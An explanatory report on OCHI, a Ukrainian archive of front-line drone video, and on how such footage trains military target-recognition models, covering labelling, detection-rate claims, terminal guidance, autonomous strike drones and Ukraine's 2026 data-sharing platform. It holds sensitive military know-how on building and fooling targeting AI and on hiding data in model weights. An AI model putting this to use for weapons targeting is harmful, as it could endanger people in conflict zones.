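# OCHI, Ukraine's archive of drone footage, and the training of military AI

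## How OCHI began and what it had collected by December 2024

OCHI (Ukrainian for "eyes") is a non-profit system that gathers live video from drone crews on Ukraine's front line, shows it to commanders and stores it. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of video since 2022, and that this footage could train military AI. Ukraine's defence ministry has its own similar systems, and press reports often confuse them with OCHI.

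### Drones, crews and jamming

When Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it had far more artillery than Ukraine. *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, attributes the spread of drones to their low cost, the ease of making them and Kyiv's hope of offsetting Russia's advantage in firepower.

The cheapest weapon of this kind is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot steers through its own camera, often straight into the target, where its explosive charge goes off. A Ukrainian who builds them told the news outlet hromadske that one made from the poorest parts would cost about $350, and one from slightly better parts around $500. More expensive models are still cheap compared with their targets. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and Space Technologies* (2025) that five drones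 at up to $3,000 each can destroy a tank worth several million. Ukraine built more than 2.2 million FPV drones in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

A drone crew is a handful of soldiers, including a pilot, with a screen and a stock of drones and batteries. They work from a dugout, a van or an abandoned house within radio range of the front. Before he spoke to Reuters, Dmitriev gave the two main kinds of pilot mottos in *Quality Training of Big Numbers of Drone Pilots Is a Priority!*: "Don't overlook" for those who fly reconnaissance, and "Don't miss" for those who fly drones into targets. Both kinds steer only by video, so every flight produces footage whether or not anyone means to keep it.

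The video and steering commands usually travel by radio, and this link is the weak point because radio interference, known as jamming, can cut it. The picture then breaks up, the drone stops responding and the crew loses it, sometimes a few seconds before it reaches the target. Onboard software that can recognise the target can guide the drone over that last stretch without the link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, lists avoiding jamming, faster decisions and less reliance on human operators among the reasons both armies want drones with AI.

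### From a shared screen to an archive

In the first year of the war, a drone's video mostly stayed with the crew that flew it. Michigan Public's *In the Russia-Ukraine war, drones are one of the most powerful weapons* (2022) describes a soldier, Sacha, watching a surveillance drone's video on a laptop in the back of a van in southern Ukraine. An officer responsible for a whole stretch of front needed to see Sacha's video and the neighbouring crews' video at the same time.

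Dmitriev's team built OCHI in 2022 for that officer, to put the feeds of all nearby crews side by side on one screen. The team began to store the video only after the system was in use, when it realised that the footage had value as a record of the war. Training AI became a purpose later still, so no one chose the cameras, angles or resolution for it. If OCHI stores what it receives, its video also has the compression and radio noise that appeared on the crew's screen, and can be much worse than what the camera captured.

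Crews and their backers had other reasons to keep video. The FPV builder who spoke to hromadske worked with a donor who kept supplying crews if they sent back video evidence of their work. By June 2026, some units were recording their flights routinely. In the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the "Apache" UAV Battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade* (2026), the battalion's chief of staff says his people record and analyse every flight and review the day's results in the evening.

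### Dmitriev, and who stands behind OCHI

The agency Interfax-Ukraine published Dmitriev's column on pilot training, which he signed as the author of the "Ochi" project, with the nickname "Tykhokhid". He wrote it after President Zelensky had ordered work on a separate drone branch of the armed forces but before that branch existed, which dates it to the first half of 2024. The column is about schools and examinations, and Dmitriev mentions OCHI only in his signature.

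Sources differ on his official position. *"Food for AI." Ukrainian system "Ochi" has collected 2 million hours*, from the IT news site dev.ua, calls him an adviser to the defence ministry. It appears to take this from Reuters, whose text has no such description. He also appeared twice on the Ukrainian television channel Espreso in 2024. *Ukrainian drone manufacturers adapt to changes on frontline* (May 2024) describes him as adviser on unmanned systems to the commander of the Land Forces, and *Ukraine develops new Dragon drone to smoke out Russian soldiers from positions* (September 2024) also describes him as an adviser to that commander. He may have advised the ministry as well. But the Land Forces are a branch of the military, while the ministry is the civilian department that develops the state's own video systems, so dev.ua's description makes OCHI look like a ministry project.

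It is unclear who pays for OCHI. Reuters calls it non-profit, but neither Reuters nor dev.ua names a donor, budget or contract. There is much stronger evidence that soldiers use it. Kateryna Aniskina's May 2025 survey of Ukraine's military software, *«БОЙОВІ СОФТИ» НА СЛУЖБІ СИЛ ОБОРОНИ* ("Combat software in the service of the defence forces") (Aniskina, 2025), lists "Ochi" among widely used products that the forces have in practical use. She marks two other products on the list as parts of the ministry's system, but not OCHI. It seems most likely that OCHI is a privately founded system in everyday military use, whose founder also had a post advising the army. Dmitriev did not say who owns the footage under such an arrangement or who could license it.

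Two combat units have names similar to that of Dmitriev's OCHI, which collects video from the crews of many units. The 425th Separate Unmanned Systems Battalion, also called "OCHI", flies reconnaissance drones, FPV drones and bombers on the Kursk front. Razom's *From Company to Unmanned Systems Battalion* (2026) recounts that it also dates back to 2022, when it was a company. "Yasni Ochi", the subject of UNITED24 Media's *He Used To Blow Up Clubs With His Music*, is a strike drone unit of the Khartiia Brigade.

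### The Reuters report

Almost everything public about the archive comes from one report by Max Hunder of Reuters, dated 20 December 2024. ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* reproduces the full text. Other outlets quickly picked up the report, including Pakistan's The Express Tribune (2024) on the same day, but they did not add a second source for the figures.

Dmitriev told Hunder that OCHI centralised and analysed the feeds of more than 15,000 front-line crews. It had collected two million hours of battlefield video since 2022 and took in another five or six terabytes on an average day. He called this "food for the AI" and said that a system given so much video would become "something supernatural". He said a model could learn combat tactics, how to spot targets, and how well weapons work, including the trajectories and angles at which a weapon does most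 damage. He was also in talks with representatives of some of Ukraine's foreign allies who had shown interest in OCHI, but he declined to say which.

These figures come only from Dmitriev. Hunder cited no document, audit or outside user to support them and named no model trained on the archive. Dmitriev spoke only about possible uses of the footage for AI.

That is still some way from a working product, which requires training a recognition model. Such a model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in an image and outputs a guess, for example that there is a tank in the lower left corner. Before training, people prepare labelled frames, which are single video images on which a person or a program has marked what each object is. The training software runs a frame through the model, compares the guess with the label, and adjusts the values slightly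 to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, across thousands of images or more, until the model also does well on frames not used in training.

Raw video has no such marks. Two million hours is 7.2 billion seconds, and labelling one frame from each second, at ten seconds a frame, would take one person about 2,300 years without a break. Some methods let a model learn general visual patterns from unlabelled video first, which reduces the labelling but doesn't eliminate it. Anyone who builds a target recogniser from OCHI's archive will label only a small part of it, and will have to choose that part well. It is unclear from Hunder's report whether OCHI had labelled any of the footage.

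Dmitriev's other two uses require more than labeled objects. To learn which angle of attack works best, a program needs each strike paired with its result, but an FPV drone's video ends at impact, so the result has to come from another drone that was watching. OCHI's original design could help here, since it brought together video from crews working in the same area, provided that it kept the time and place of each recording. Tactics are the vaguest of the three uses. A model would have to learn from long stretches of video what each side was trying to do, and someone would have to decide what counts as doing it well.

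Hunder asked two outside analysts about the archive. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, said such a large pool of data was extremely valuable for teaching AI systems to identify what they see and decide what to do next. He said people recognise a road, a natural obstacle or an ambush by intuition, but machines need training to tell them apart. Kateryna Bondar of the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also a Washington research institute, said that both the size of the data set and the quality of the images mattered, because models learn to recognise targets from shapes and colours. Quality matters for an archive of drone footage because jamming can blur a vehicle until much of its shape and colour is lost, and even a million more hours of such footage would add little.

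Hunder also reported that thousands of drones were already using AI to fly into targets without a human pilot. The Institute for the Study of War, however, found that neither side had used AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. Both can be right, because even ten thousand such drones would have been less than half of one per cent of the FPV drones that Ukraine built in 2024.

### How big the archive is

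Nobody outside OCHI has counted the hours, but the published figures can be compared for consistency. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so two million hours is 228 years of continuous video, as Reuters says. The daily rate depends on when storage began, and Dmitriev gave only the year, so the table uses three possible start dates and counts from each to 20 December 2024. Its figures also depend on the assumptions that video arrived at a steady pace, that 15,000 crews took part throughout and that 5.5 terabytes a day is the average for the whole period.

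| Storage begins | Days | Hours of video a day | Minutes per crew a day | Gigabytes per hour | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 (the invasion) | 1,030 | 1,940 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Early July 2022 | 900 | 2,220 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 January 2023 | 719 | 2,780 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Ordinary compressed high-definition video runs at roughly three to eight megabits a second, and all three results in the last column fall inside that range, so the hours and the terabytes are consistent with each other. This is a weak test, since both numbers came from the same man, but an invented or badly garbled figure could easily have fallen outside that range.

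Nine minutes a day per crew is surprisingly little, because a small surveillance drone stays up for around half an hour on one battery and a busy crew flies many times a day. The assumptions probably explain part of the gap, since 15,000 is the count for late 2024, and with fewer crews in the early years, each would have supplied more. FPV drones also make short flights, which lowers the total. Even so, the archive looks like a sample, perhaps a small one, of what these crews filmed, and how OCHI obtained that sample is unknown.

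At 5.5 terabytes a day, 900 days of footage is about five petabytes. Bare hard disks for that much data would have cost something like $100,000 in 2024, before back-up copies, servers and staff, so the size alone does not imply a state budget. The archive is still large for the field. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reported that a data set of drone footage from the war, launched by the American company Enabled Intelligence in June 2026, had a little over half a million hours. That is about a quarter of what Dmitriev claimed for OCHI eighteen months earlier.

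### The state's parallel system

The Ukrainian military's main tool for sharing a live picture of the battlefield is DELTA, which soldiers open on a phone or tablet. It began as a digital map, but according to Aniskina it had grown into a set of linked products that also handles parts of command by the time it formally entered service in August 2024. One soldier told her that DELTA was like a twenty-storey building and the other systems were like cottages. In May 2026 the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told a Senate committee that DELTA joined every drone, sensor and strike platform in a single network, according to *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* ("Drones, 'Delta' and others"), a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty report by Legalov and Baryshnikov (2026).

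Vezha is the part of DELTA that does the same job as OCHI. It streams live drone video so that crews, artillery and command posts can watch, discuss and interpret it together. Rubryka's *Solutions to win* (2024) reported the ministry's announcement that Vezha had joined DELTA on 14 October 2024, two months before Dmitriev spoke to Reuters. The deputy minister Kateryna Chernohorenko said that with Vezha the military could analyse footage from hundreds of drones and identify and sort more than 4,000 targets a day. The ministry also runs Avengers, which uses AI to detect Russian equipment in drone video.

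Vezha's history partly resembles OCHI's. A territorial defence battalion, the 411th "Yastruby", first made a platform for its own needs. The ministry's innovation centre then began building a common one on DELTA with help from two existing streaming teams, Tube and Raven, and another military technology centre wrote the streaming core. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Kateryna Chernohorenko* lists these contributors but not OCHI. Hunder likewise treated Avengers as a separate system, about which the ministry declined to give him any information. Neither account mentions footage passing from OCHI to the ministry, so there was no public reason to think that Dmitriev's two million hours were part of the battlefield data the ministry opened to British companies in 2026 (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

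## How drone video becomes a model that recognises targets

There is no known public account of how OCHI processes its video. The best-documented case is Avengers, the defence ministry team behind the detection software in DELTA. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) described the team's work in 2025 in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and manufacturers, so much of what follows is the builders' own account.

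### From road cameras to a common data set

Avengers began in 2022 as a group of volunteers. As Russian columns moved along Ukraine's highways, the volunteers collected footage from fixed roadside cameras, marked the vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. Metadata stored with the video gave the location. Fixed cameras made recognition easier because the angle and background stayed the same, and a truck at a given spot on the road always appeared at about the same size.

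Then Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, and in most areas their equipment no longer moved freely along the roads. The camera footage became less useful, and so did the models trained on it. The team switched to drone video, in which a tank may fill the picture or take up a dozen pixels, and may be filmed from the side or from straight above. No commercial product could pick out Russian equipment in such footage. The team wanted models to help its analysts mark frames, but training those models required marked frames, so people had to mark the first ones by hand. The ministry had too few staff for this, and volunteers and private companies did part of the work.

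With so many groups labelling footage, the labels had to be consistent. If one group marks a burnt-out wreck as a tank and another leaves it unmarked, the training software makes contradictory corrections and the model gets worse. The Avengers team therefore wrote common rules covering resolution, season, metadata and other properties of the footage. Bondar calls the result a "universal military data set". Because the set follows the same rules throughout, developers can filter it, for example by altitude and camera type.

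The team also built a second data set for testing models, with no content in common with the first. This separation is especially important for video because neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a model trained on one and tested on the other can score very well just by memorising the scene. The test set also deliberately includes difficult cases. For a model that should find a particular Russian tank, it includes images of the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net.

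Experience led the team to train many small models, each for a single kind of data, such as footage from a particular drone, instead of one large model. Bondar reports that small models can be much more accurate on drone footage. They also need less computing power, which matters for software that has to process 30 or more frames a second, and they fit on the cheap chips that drones carry. Even so, the ministry saves its later, slower analysis for the video that people find hardest to interpret, such as low-resolution footage from high up. A low-flying Mavic, a small Chinese-made commercial drone, usually gives a picture clear enough for a person to interpret.

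### Billions of frames, millions of labels

OCHI's two million hours of video contain about 216 billion frames at 30 frames a second. Avengers Labs, the platform on which companies can train models, has five million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published in August 2026. At the same frame rate, those would last about 46 hours. The two archives are separate, so the ratio of about 43,000 to one shows only how scarce labelled frames are compared with filmed ones.

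Press reports blur this distinction. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026) repeats a drone analyst's remark that Ukraine collected about 228 years of drone video in 2024, and adds that this data is now used to train AI. The number is almost certainly Dmitriev's total for OCHI since 2022. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on that archive.

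Forty-six hours of frames can be enough to train a useful model if they are varied. The ministry's frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* (2026). If there were 50,000 flights, that would average 100 frames from each. A hundred frames from different moments are far more useful than a hundred consecutive ones, which cover about three seconds. A model needs to train on the same tank from several angles, in thermal images and half hidden under trees. An archive of OCHI's size is valuable mainly because it is more likely to contain rare scenes, such as a particular air defence radar in snow. Finding them still takes either good records or a detector that already works.

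Software can do some of the labelling. For *Z-FPV-v1*, a data set for detecting FPV drones that lie in wait for their targets, people labelled a few key frames by hand. A tracking program then labelled the frames in between, and people corrected the result. Each label takes much less work this way, although many of the additional labels are for nearly identical pictures.

Something similar probably explains the offer from Enabled Intelligence, the American company with half a million hours of footage from the war. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop (*Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, 2026) that the footage came already labelled and checked. At 30 frames a second, that would be 54 billion frames, far too many to mark by hand. Kant did not say how many frames were labelled or where the video came from. His company sells data preparation, but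 he is right that such data is "only valuable if someone has done the hard work of making it usable".

### What "70 per cent" leaves out

In 2024 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said that Avengers detected 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure depends heavily on how much video Avengers processed and how much equipment the cameras filmed, and it may include the same tank several times.

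In May 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that Avengers could identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video, taking 2.2 seconds for a single item. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, gave the same two figures that October and said that night-time detection was still in development, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). By August 2026 the ministry was claiming a 70 per cent identification rate for "all enemy targets", by day and by night, and its training data included infantry.

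The number stayed the same while the task grew. That could be progress, since a person on foot is much smaller than a tank and night video is often thermal, or the ministry may have kept using an old figure. The ministry has not published the test behind the figure.

The ministry also said in August that the system processed more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in July 2026, gives a figure of more than 75,000 streams a day for DELTA as a whole. If "stream" means the same thing in both, the detection software covers only about one stream in twenty.

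A more serious gap is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless objects that the software wrongly marks as targets. A program that marked every object as a target would find all the tanks. Detection software typically scores each possible object, and its developers choose the score above which it raises an alarm. Lowering that threshold finds more tanks but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate.

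Suppose a day's footage contains 100,000 objects, 1,000 of them real targets, and the software finds 70 per cent of those targets. The table shows how much the result depends on the missing number.

| False alarm rate | Real targets found | False detections | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 700 | 99 | 88% |
| 1% | 700 | 990 | 41% |
| 5% | 700 | 4,950 | 12% |

With 99 harmless objects for every target, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent means that more than half of the alarms are wrong. The ministry probably knows its own false alarm rate, since Bondar mentions that the Avengers test set allows accurate assessment of false positives, but it has published only the 70 per cent figure.

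It is also unclear what counts as finding a target. A tank that stays in view for 20 seconds appears in 600 frames, and marking it in one of them might be enough. And "all enemy targets" can only mean those that somebody identified in the test footage, so the total excludes any tank that everyone missed.

### Who picks the target

In a command post, a person can check each alarm. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes a bunker where software drew coloured frames on live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where it was hard to tell. When a frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. In Vezha, according to the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, a person classifies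 each object only as far as the evidence allows, sometimes only as "car" or "unknown". This kind of analysis is in everyday use. A false alarm usually takes someone a few seconds to dismiss, unless that person is too tired or hurried to check.

Terminal guidance, in which the operator chooses the target and software flies the last stretch, is also in use. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its version for CSIS, a module that costs about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a moving truck in a zoomed-in part of the picture and flips a switch, and a red square appears around the truck. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline.

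The simplest software of this kind stores the patch of picture that the pilot selected and follows it, without needing to recognise what it shows. Terminal guidance can therefore spread without an archive like OCHI's. Labelled footage becomes necessary when the software has to find the target itself, or find it again after it has gone behind a tree. Even then, the footage need not come from the military. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, trained its detector on openly available data, and Bondar reports that it locks on to targets from a kilometre away. The detector's categories include civilian cars as well as tanks and infantry.

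The most demanding task for a drone is to search an assigned area and find a target itself. In August 2026 the ministry named this and terminal guidance as two of the most common scenarios for models trained on Avengers data. It said only that the drone then acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which does not make clear whether a person approves the strike. A drone that strikes without such approval is an autonomous weapon system.

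Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, had been more cautious two months earlier. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), he said his side was pursuing an approach in which AI recommends and a person decides. He could imagine full autonomy for a gun turret covering a direction from which only the enemy could come, but not simply wherever civilians might be present. Drone swarms were still at the pilot stage. The software for searching an area evidently exists, but it is unknown how often it strikes anything on the ground without a person's approval.

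The evidence of autonomy is better in the air, against the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, describes interceptors that find, track and destroy Shaheds with 95 per cent of the process automated, after combat trials in the Kharkiv region. LB.ua reports that the system automates 95 per cent of interceptions, a much larger claim and probably a garbled version of the first. Autonomy is easier to start in the sky because there are far fewer harmless objects there than in a village or a field.

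### Whether guided drones hit more often

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that one or two drones can then achieve what previously took eight or nine. The two claims are roughly consistent, since a crew needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12 per cent success rate and between one and two at 75 per cent.

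The figures come from interviews, some of them with people who sell the equipment, and no controlled trial supports them. The gain also depends on the pilot. Highly skilled operators reached 30 to 50 per cent by hand, so guidance would roughly double their hit rate. A "hit" means that the drone lands within a reasonable distance of the chosen point, so it may strike a tank's thick armour and fail to destroy it.

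The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) gives a much less favourable assessment. It cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing drones with machine vision for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". His quadcopters struggled to get within range and to follow moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, whereas Bondar gives an average of one kilometre in combat. Different cameras may explain the gap, because many FPV drones carry cheap analogue ones with poor resolution, and some guidance modules need a digital replacement. Russia also had failures. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 strike drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, veers away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

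Both armies had meanwhile turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect signals sent through the cable, so these drones solve much of the same problem without AI.

By mid-2026 the institute's conclusion that neither side used AI drones at scale looked out of date for terminal guidance. Tsvok listed terminal guidance among the uses that already worked, and the ministry said that dozens of AI and computer vision systems were in operation at the front, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Opens AI Dataroom with Real Battlefield Data for Defense Companies* (2026). Neither said how many drones carry such software. The last firm figure comes from Bondar, who reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024.

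Evidence on how much the software helps has hardly improved. In May 2026 UNITED24 Media repeated a claim from Forces News, a British military outlet, that AI can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. Bondar had written "three to four times" a year earlier, so this may be the same estimate. When LB.ua asked Tsvok how he would measure AI's contribution, he said his centre was still working that out with the units.

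### Why models age

A model works best on scenes that resemble its training data, and scenes at the front keep changing. The roadside-camera models became much less useful within months because the fighting moved. Camouflage also makes models less useful, but more gradually. When crews cover their vehicles with nets and branches, a model trained on bare vehicles starts to miss them, and its developers have to collect and label new examples. Decoys cause the opposite error, since a model, like a person, can mistake an inflatable tank for a real one.

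Bondar says AI counters decoys and camouflage, but in the same report she lists both among the main obstacles to target recognition. Both claims can be true at different times. A model retrained on the current inflatable tanks may tell them from real ones until someone changes the design. This is one reason the developers she interviewed prefer small models, which they can retrain and replace quickly.

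The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. It then updates all the stations remotely. Video probably takes longer, because the new type may look different from every angle and people have to mark it in each picture. The test set also needs renewing, because a score of 70 per cent on last year's vehicles may not hold for this year's.

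For training a model to recognise targets, last month's footage in OCHI may be more useful than a whole year of footage from the start of the war. Video from 2022 still shows the terrain and the basic shapes of the vehicles, but it was filmed with older cameras and often shows vehicles without the nets and cages that came later.

### Learning weapon effects and tactics

Weapon effects were another of the uses Dmitriev named, and the state has begun to record what each strike achieved. DELTA collected 820,000 reports on the results of engagements in the year to July 2026. The ministry's ePoints programme rewards units for confirmed strikes; crews record each result on video in DELTA and a state fund verifies it, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026) explains.

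These are close to the labels such a model would need, but they are likely to leave out misses, because a programme that rewards hits gives crews little reason to report them. Suppose that 90 per cent of recorded hits on tanks came from behind. That might mean that attacks from behind work best, or just that crews nearly always attack from behind. Telling which is true would require records of failed attacks. OCHI stored live video whether or not the strike succeeded, so it might help if it kept the footage of those failures.

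In the known use of these records so far, people analyse the statistics themselves. Army Technology describes officials using verified strike video to decide what to buy and which methods to repeat. There is no public sign of a model that has learned the best angle of attack from video.

There is even less evidence about tactics. The ministry lists forecasting enemy behaviour within DELTA among the AI systems in use at the front, but it gives no method or accuracy, and the forecasts may rely on map positions and reports instead of video. Tsvok's centre has built SPECTR, a chatbot linked to DELTA that commanders were soon to test when planning attacks, according to Méheut and Konovalova. They describe an assistant that answers questions and do not suggest that it learned tactics from drone footage.

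## How combat footage became something Ukraine trades, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 President Zelensky and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, agreed to feed "technology data sets" from the front line into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). Ukraine had no policy on sharing such data at the time, and took another fifteen months to set up a legal procedure and a platform and to name the first foreign country to use them.

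### From "cards" to a government resolution

On 6 August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, announced that he had signed an order to bring DELTA into use at every level of the armed forces. DELTA would become "the only source for all data exchange". Rozouvan noted in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU* that it was unclear when this would be complete, and that soldiers also used another popular map system, Kropyva. The order matters for the trade in footage because a ministry can most easily license what it already holds, and video that passes through DELTA is in a state system, unlike video on a crew's laptop or in a volunteer archive.

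That same month Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister for digital affairs, told Reuters that Ukraine's data was "priceless for any country". He called it one of Ukraine's "cards", apparently in reply to Donald Trump, who had told Zelensky in February that he had none. Ukraine was still "very careful" about sharing the data and was working out a policy, as Hunder reported in *Ukraine touts 'priceless' battlefield data as key to West's support*. Fedorov also explained that, to persuade units to hand over data, the state gives them points for confirmed strikes, which they can exchange for drones, jammers and other equipment. Units received about 500,000 drones this way in the scheme's first year.

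In January 2026 Fedorov became defence minister. About a week later he promised to let allies train their models on Ukraine's combat data, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. That month the digital ministry launched its own project, Brave1 Dataroom. Odessa Journal describes it as a secure environment for Ukrainian companies, built on software from the American firm Palantir and starting with images of Shaheds and other aerial targets. It is separate from the defence ministry's platform, but both let users train models on combat data without receiving the data itself.

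The government announced the defence ministry's version on 12 March 2026. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko called it an "experimental project", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). In Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, Fedorov said Ukraine hoped for faster development of AI that it could use against Russia. The legal basis was Cabinet Resolution No. 310. The platform apparently had no public name yet.

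### How a company trains on video it cannot take away

The law firm Asters summarised the resolution in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. A company first sends the ministry details of its ownership and management, along with evidence that it has no links to Russia and is not under sanctions. The ministry has 30 days to review the application. If the company qualifies, for example as a state defence contractor, the two sides sign an agreement.

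That agreement has to cover where and for how long the company may use the platform, what it must keep confidential, how the ministry will check compliance and whether subcontractors may take part. The permission is non-exclusive, so the ministry can give the same access to a competitor. Ukrainian companies pay nothing, while whether foreign companies pay a fee depends on the agreement. Foreign defence ministries can also gain access under a treaty or a separate agreement, unless their state is in an excluded group, such as states with serious failings in their controls on money laundering.

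Developers then send their training and validation code to a protected platform, Yurii Myronenko of the defence ministry told UNITED24 Media. There the code trains and tests the model on the labelled frames. Myronenko told Macaulay (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's plans to become a global military data hub*, that a further layer of software between the data and the client keeps outside programs from reaching the data on their own. Developers can take away a trained model but no footage. Three developments tested on the platform were in use on the battlefield by September 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*.

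The rule mainly protects soldiers. A developer of AI for the National Guard's drones, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press (*9,000 drones, terabytes a day*) that training video could reveal where units operate, what tactics they use and how they choose targets. The ministry therefore also anonymises the data and delays its release, as Livingstone reported, but it has not said for how long. A delay of a few weeks would make little difference to a model that recognises tanks, but could make the data much less useful against a new type of drone or camouflage.

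Myronenko says that the platform follows American security standards, that one of the Big Four accounting firms audits it every year, and that Ukraine's state communications security body gave it "very high marks". That body is probably the agency he used to chair. The ministry does not appear to have published any of these assessments.

A dishonest developer could smuggle some footage out inside a model by writing training code that hides pictures among the model's numbers. But the small models that fit on drones have little room for this. A model with ten million adjustable values, at two bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes. Even if the developer filled all of that with compressed pictures of 50 kilobytes each, making the model useless, it would hold only 400 of the five million frames.

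The larger gap is in control over a working model. Once a company has the model on its own computers, the ban on copying footage no longer limits what the company does with the model. The agreement may limit this, since it has to specify a territory and a term of use, and Ukraine's export control service must approve any export of military goods by the ministry under the project. Asters' summary mentions no rule on who owns a trained model or whether a company may sell it to a third country. Individual agreements may include such terms, but neither the ministry nor the companies appear to have published any. A contract also gives no protection if a drone carrying the model comes down on the Russian side and engineers there copy its software.

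### What Britain received and what it gave

In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced that it had given Ukrainian companies access to the platform, now called Avengers Labs, and that the first of them had signed licensing agreements. Zelensky had dismissed Fedorov on 16 July in a reshuffle that exposed a split between the military's old guard and younger innovators, as AP's *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up* (2026) recounts.

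Ukraine continued his data policy without him. On 24 August Zelensky and the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv that was to give Britain access to Avengers Labs. On 25 September the two defence ministries announced that up to 12 British companies would be able to train models there. The British ministry invited proposals, particularly for technology that works without communications or satellite navigation. More than 30 Ukrainian companies were already using the platform.

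Both governments called Britain the first foreign partner to join the platform. It signed up more than five months after headlines in March said that Ukraine was opening its data to allies. Livingstone reported that Ukraine had shared some training data with allies before Britain joined.

What Ukraine gets in return is much less clear. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* promises the support of British universities, researchers and technology companies, but gives no sum. In March, Macaulay had asked Myronenko about a commercial fee. Myronenko did not answer directly, but said Ukraine's priority was companies from close partner countries that could help with specific military problems. A country might also offer other data, resources or ammunition.

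The British defence ministry gives money to Danylo Tsvok's AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, according to AP (2026), though nothing public links that money to Avengers Labs. Around the time of the August signing, Burnham announced that the missile maker MBDA could release classified information on the British parts of the long-range SCALP missile, so that Ukraine could set up assembly lines. The British government mentioned this alongside the data deal but did not call it payment. The arrangement looks more like barter between allies than a sale, though Britain might have given much of this help anyway.

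British plans for the data go beyond steering drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions". One pilot project under the partnership uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. Its first use is to protect a British defence site from protesters and hostile actors trying to gather intelligence. This project may not involve any drone video.

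### Does the data give Ukraine leverage?

In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (2026), Jake Steckler of the research organisation GovAI and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace start from the dominance of the United States and China in AI. Most other countries, they argue, can't build the most advanced systems and will depend on foreign suppliers who can switch off their access. But such a country can still bargain if it controls something that the AI powers need and can't easily produce. Their model is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs.

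Steckler and Winter-Levy think Ukraine has two such assets, its drone industry and its combat data. But data is hard to bargain with, because once a country hands over a copy, it can no longer withhold it. They think the access rule solves this problem. Partners have to keep coming back because they never own the footage, and a single centre in the ministry can change or withdraw their permission. The war also keeps producing new data, so a partner that leaves can no longer keep its models up to date.

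They don't think Ukraine can credibly threaten to cut anyone off, because it depends too heavily on American support and would probably be hurt most if it carried out the threat. It can instead make its data part of a continuing relationship that would be damaging to leave.

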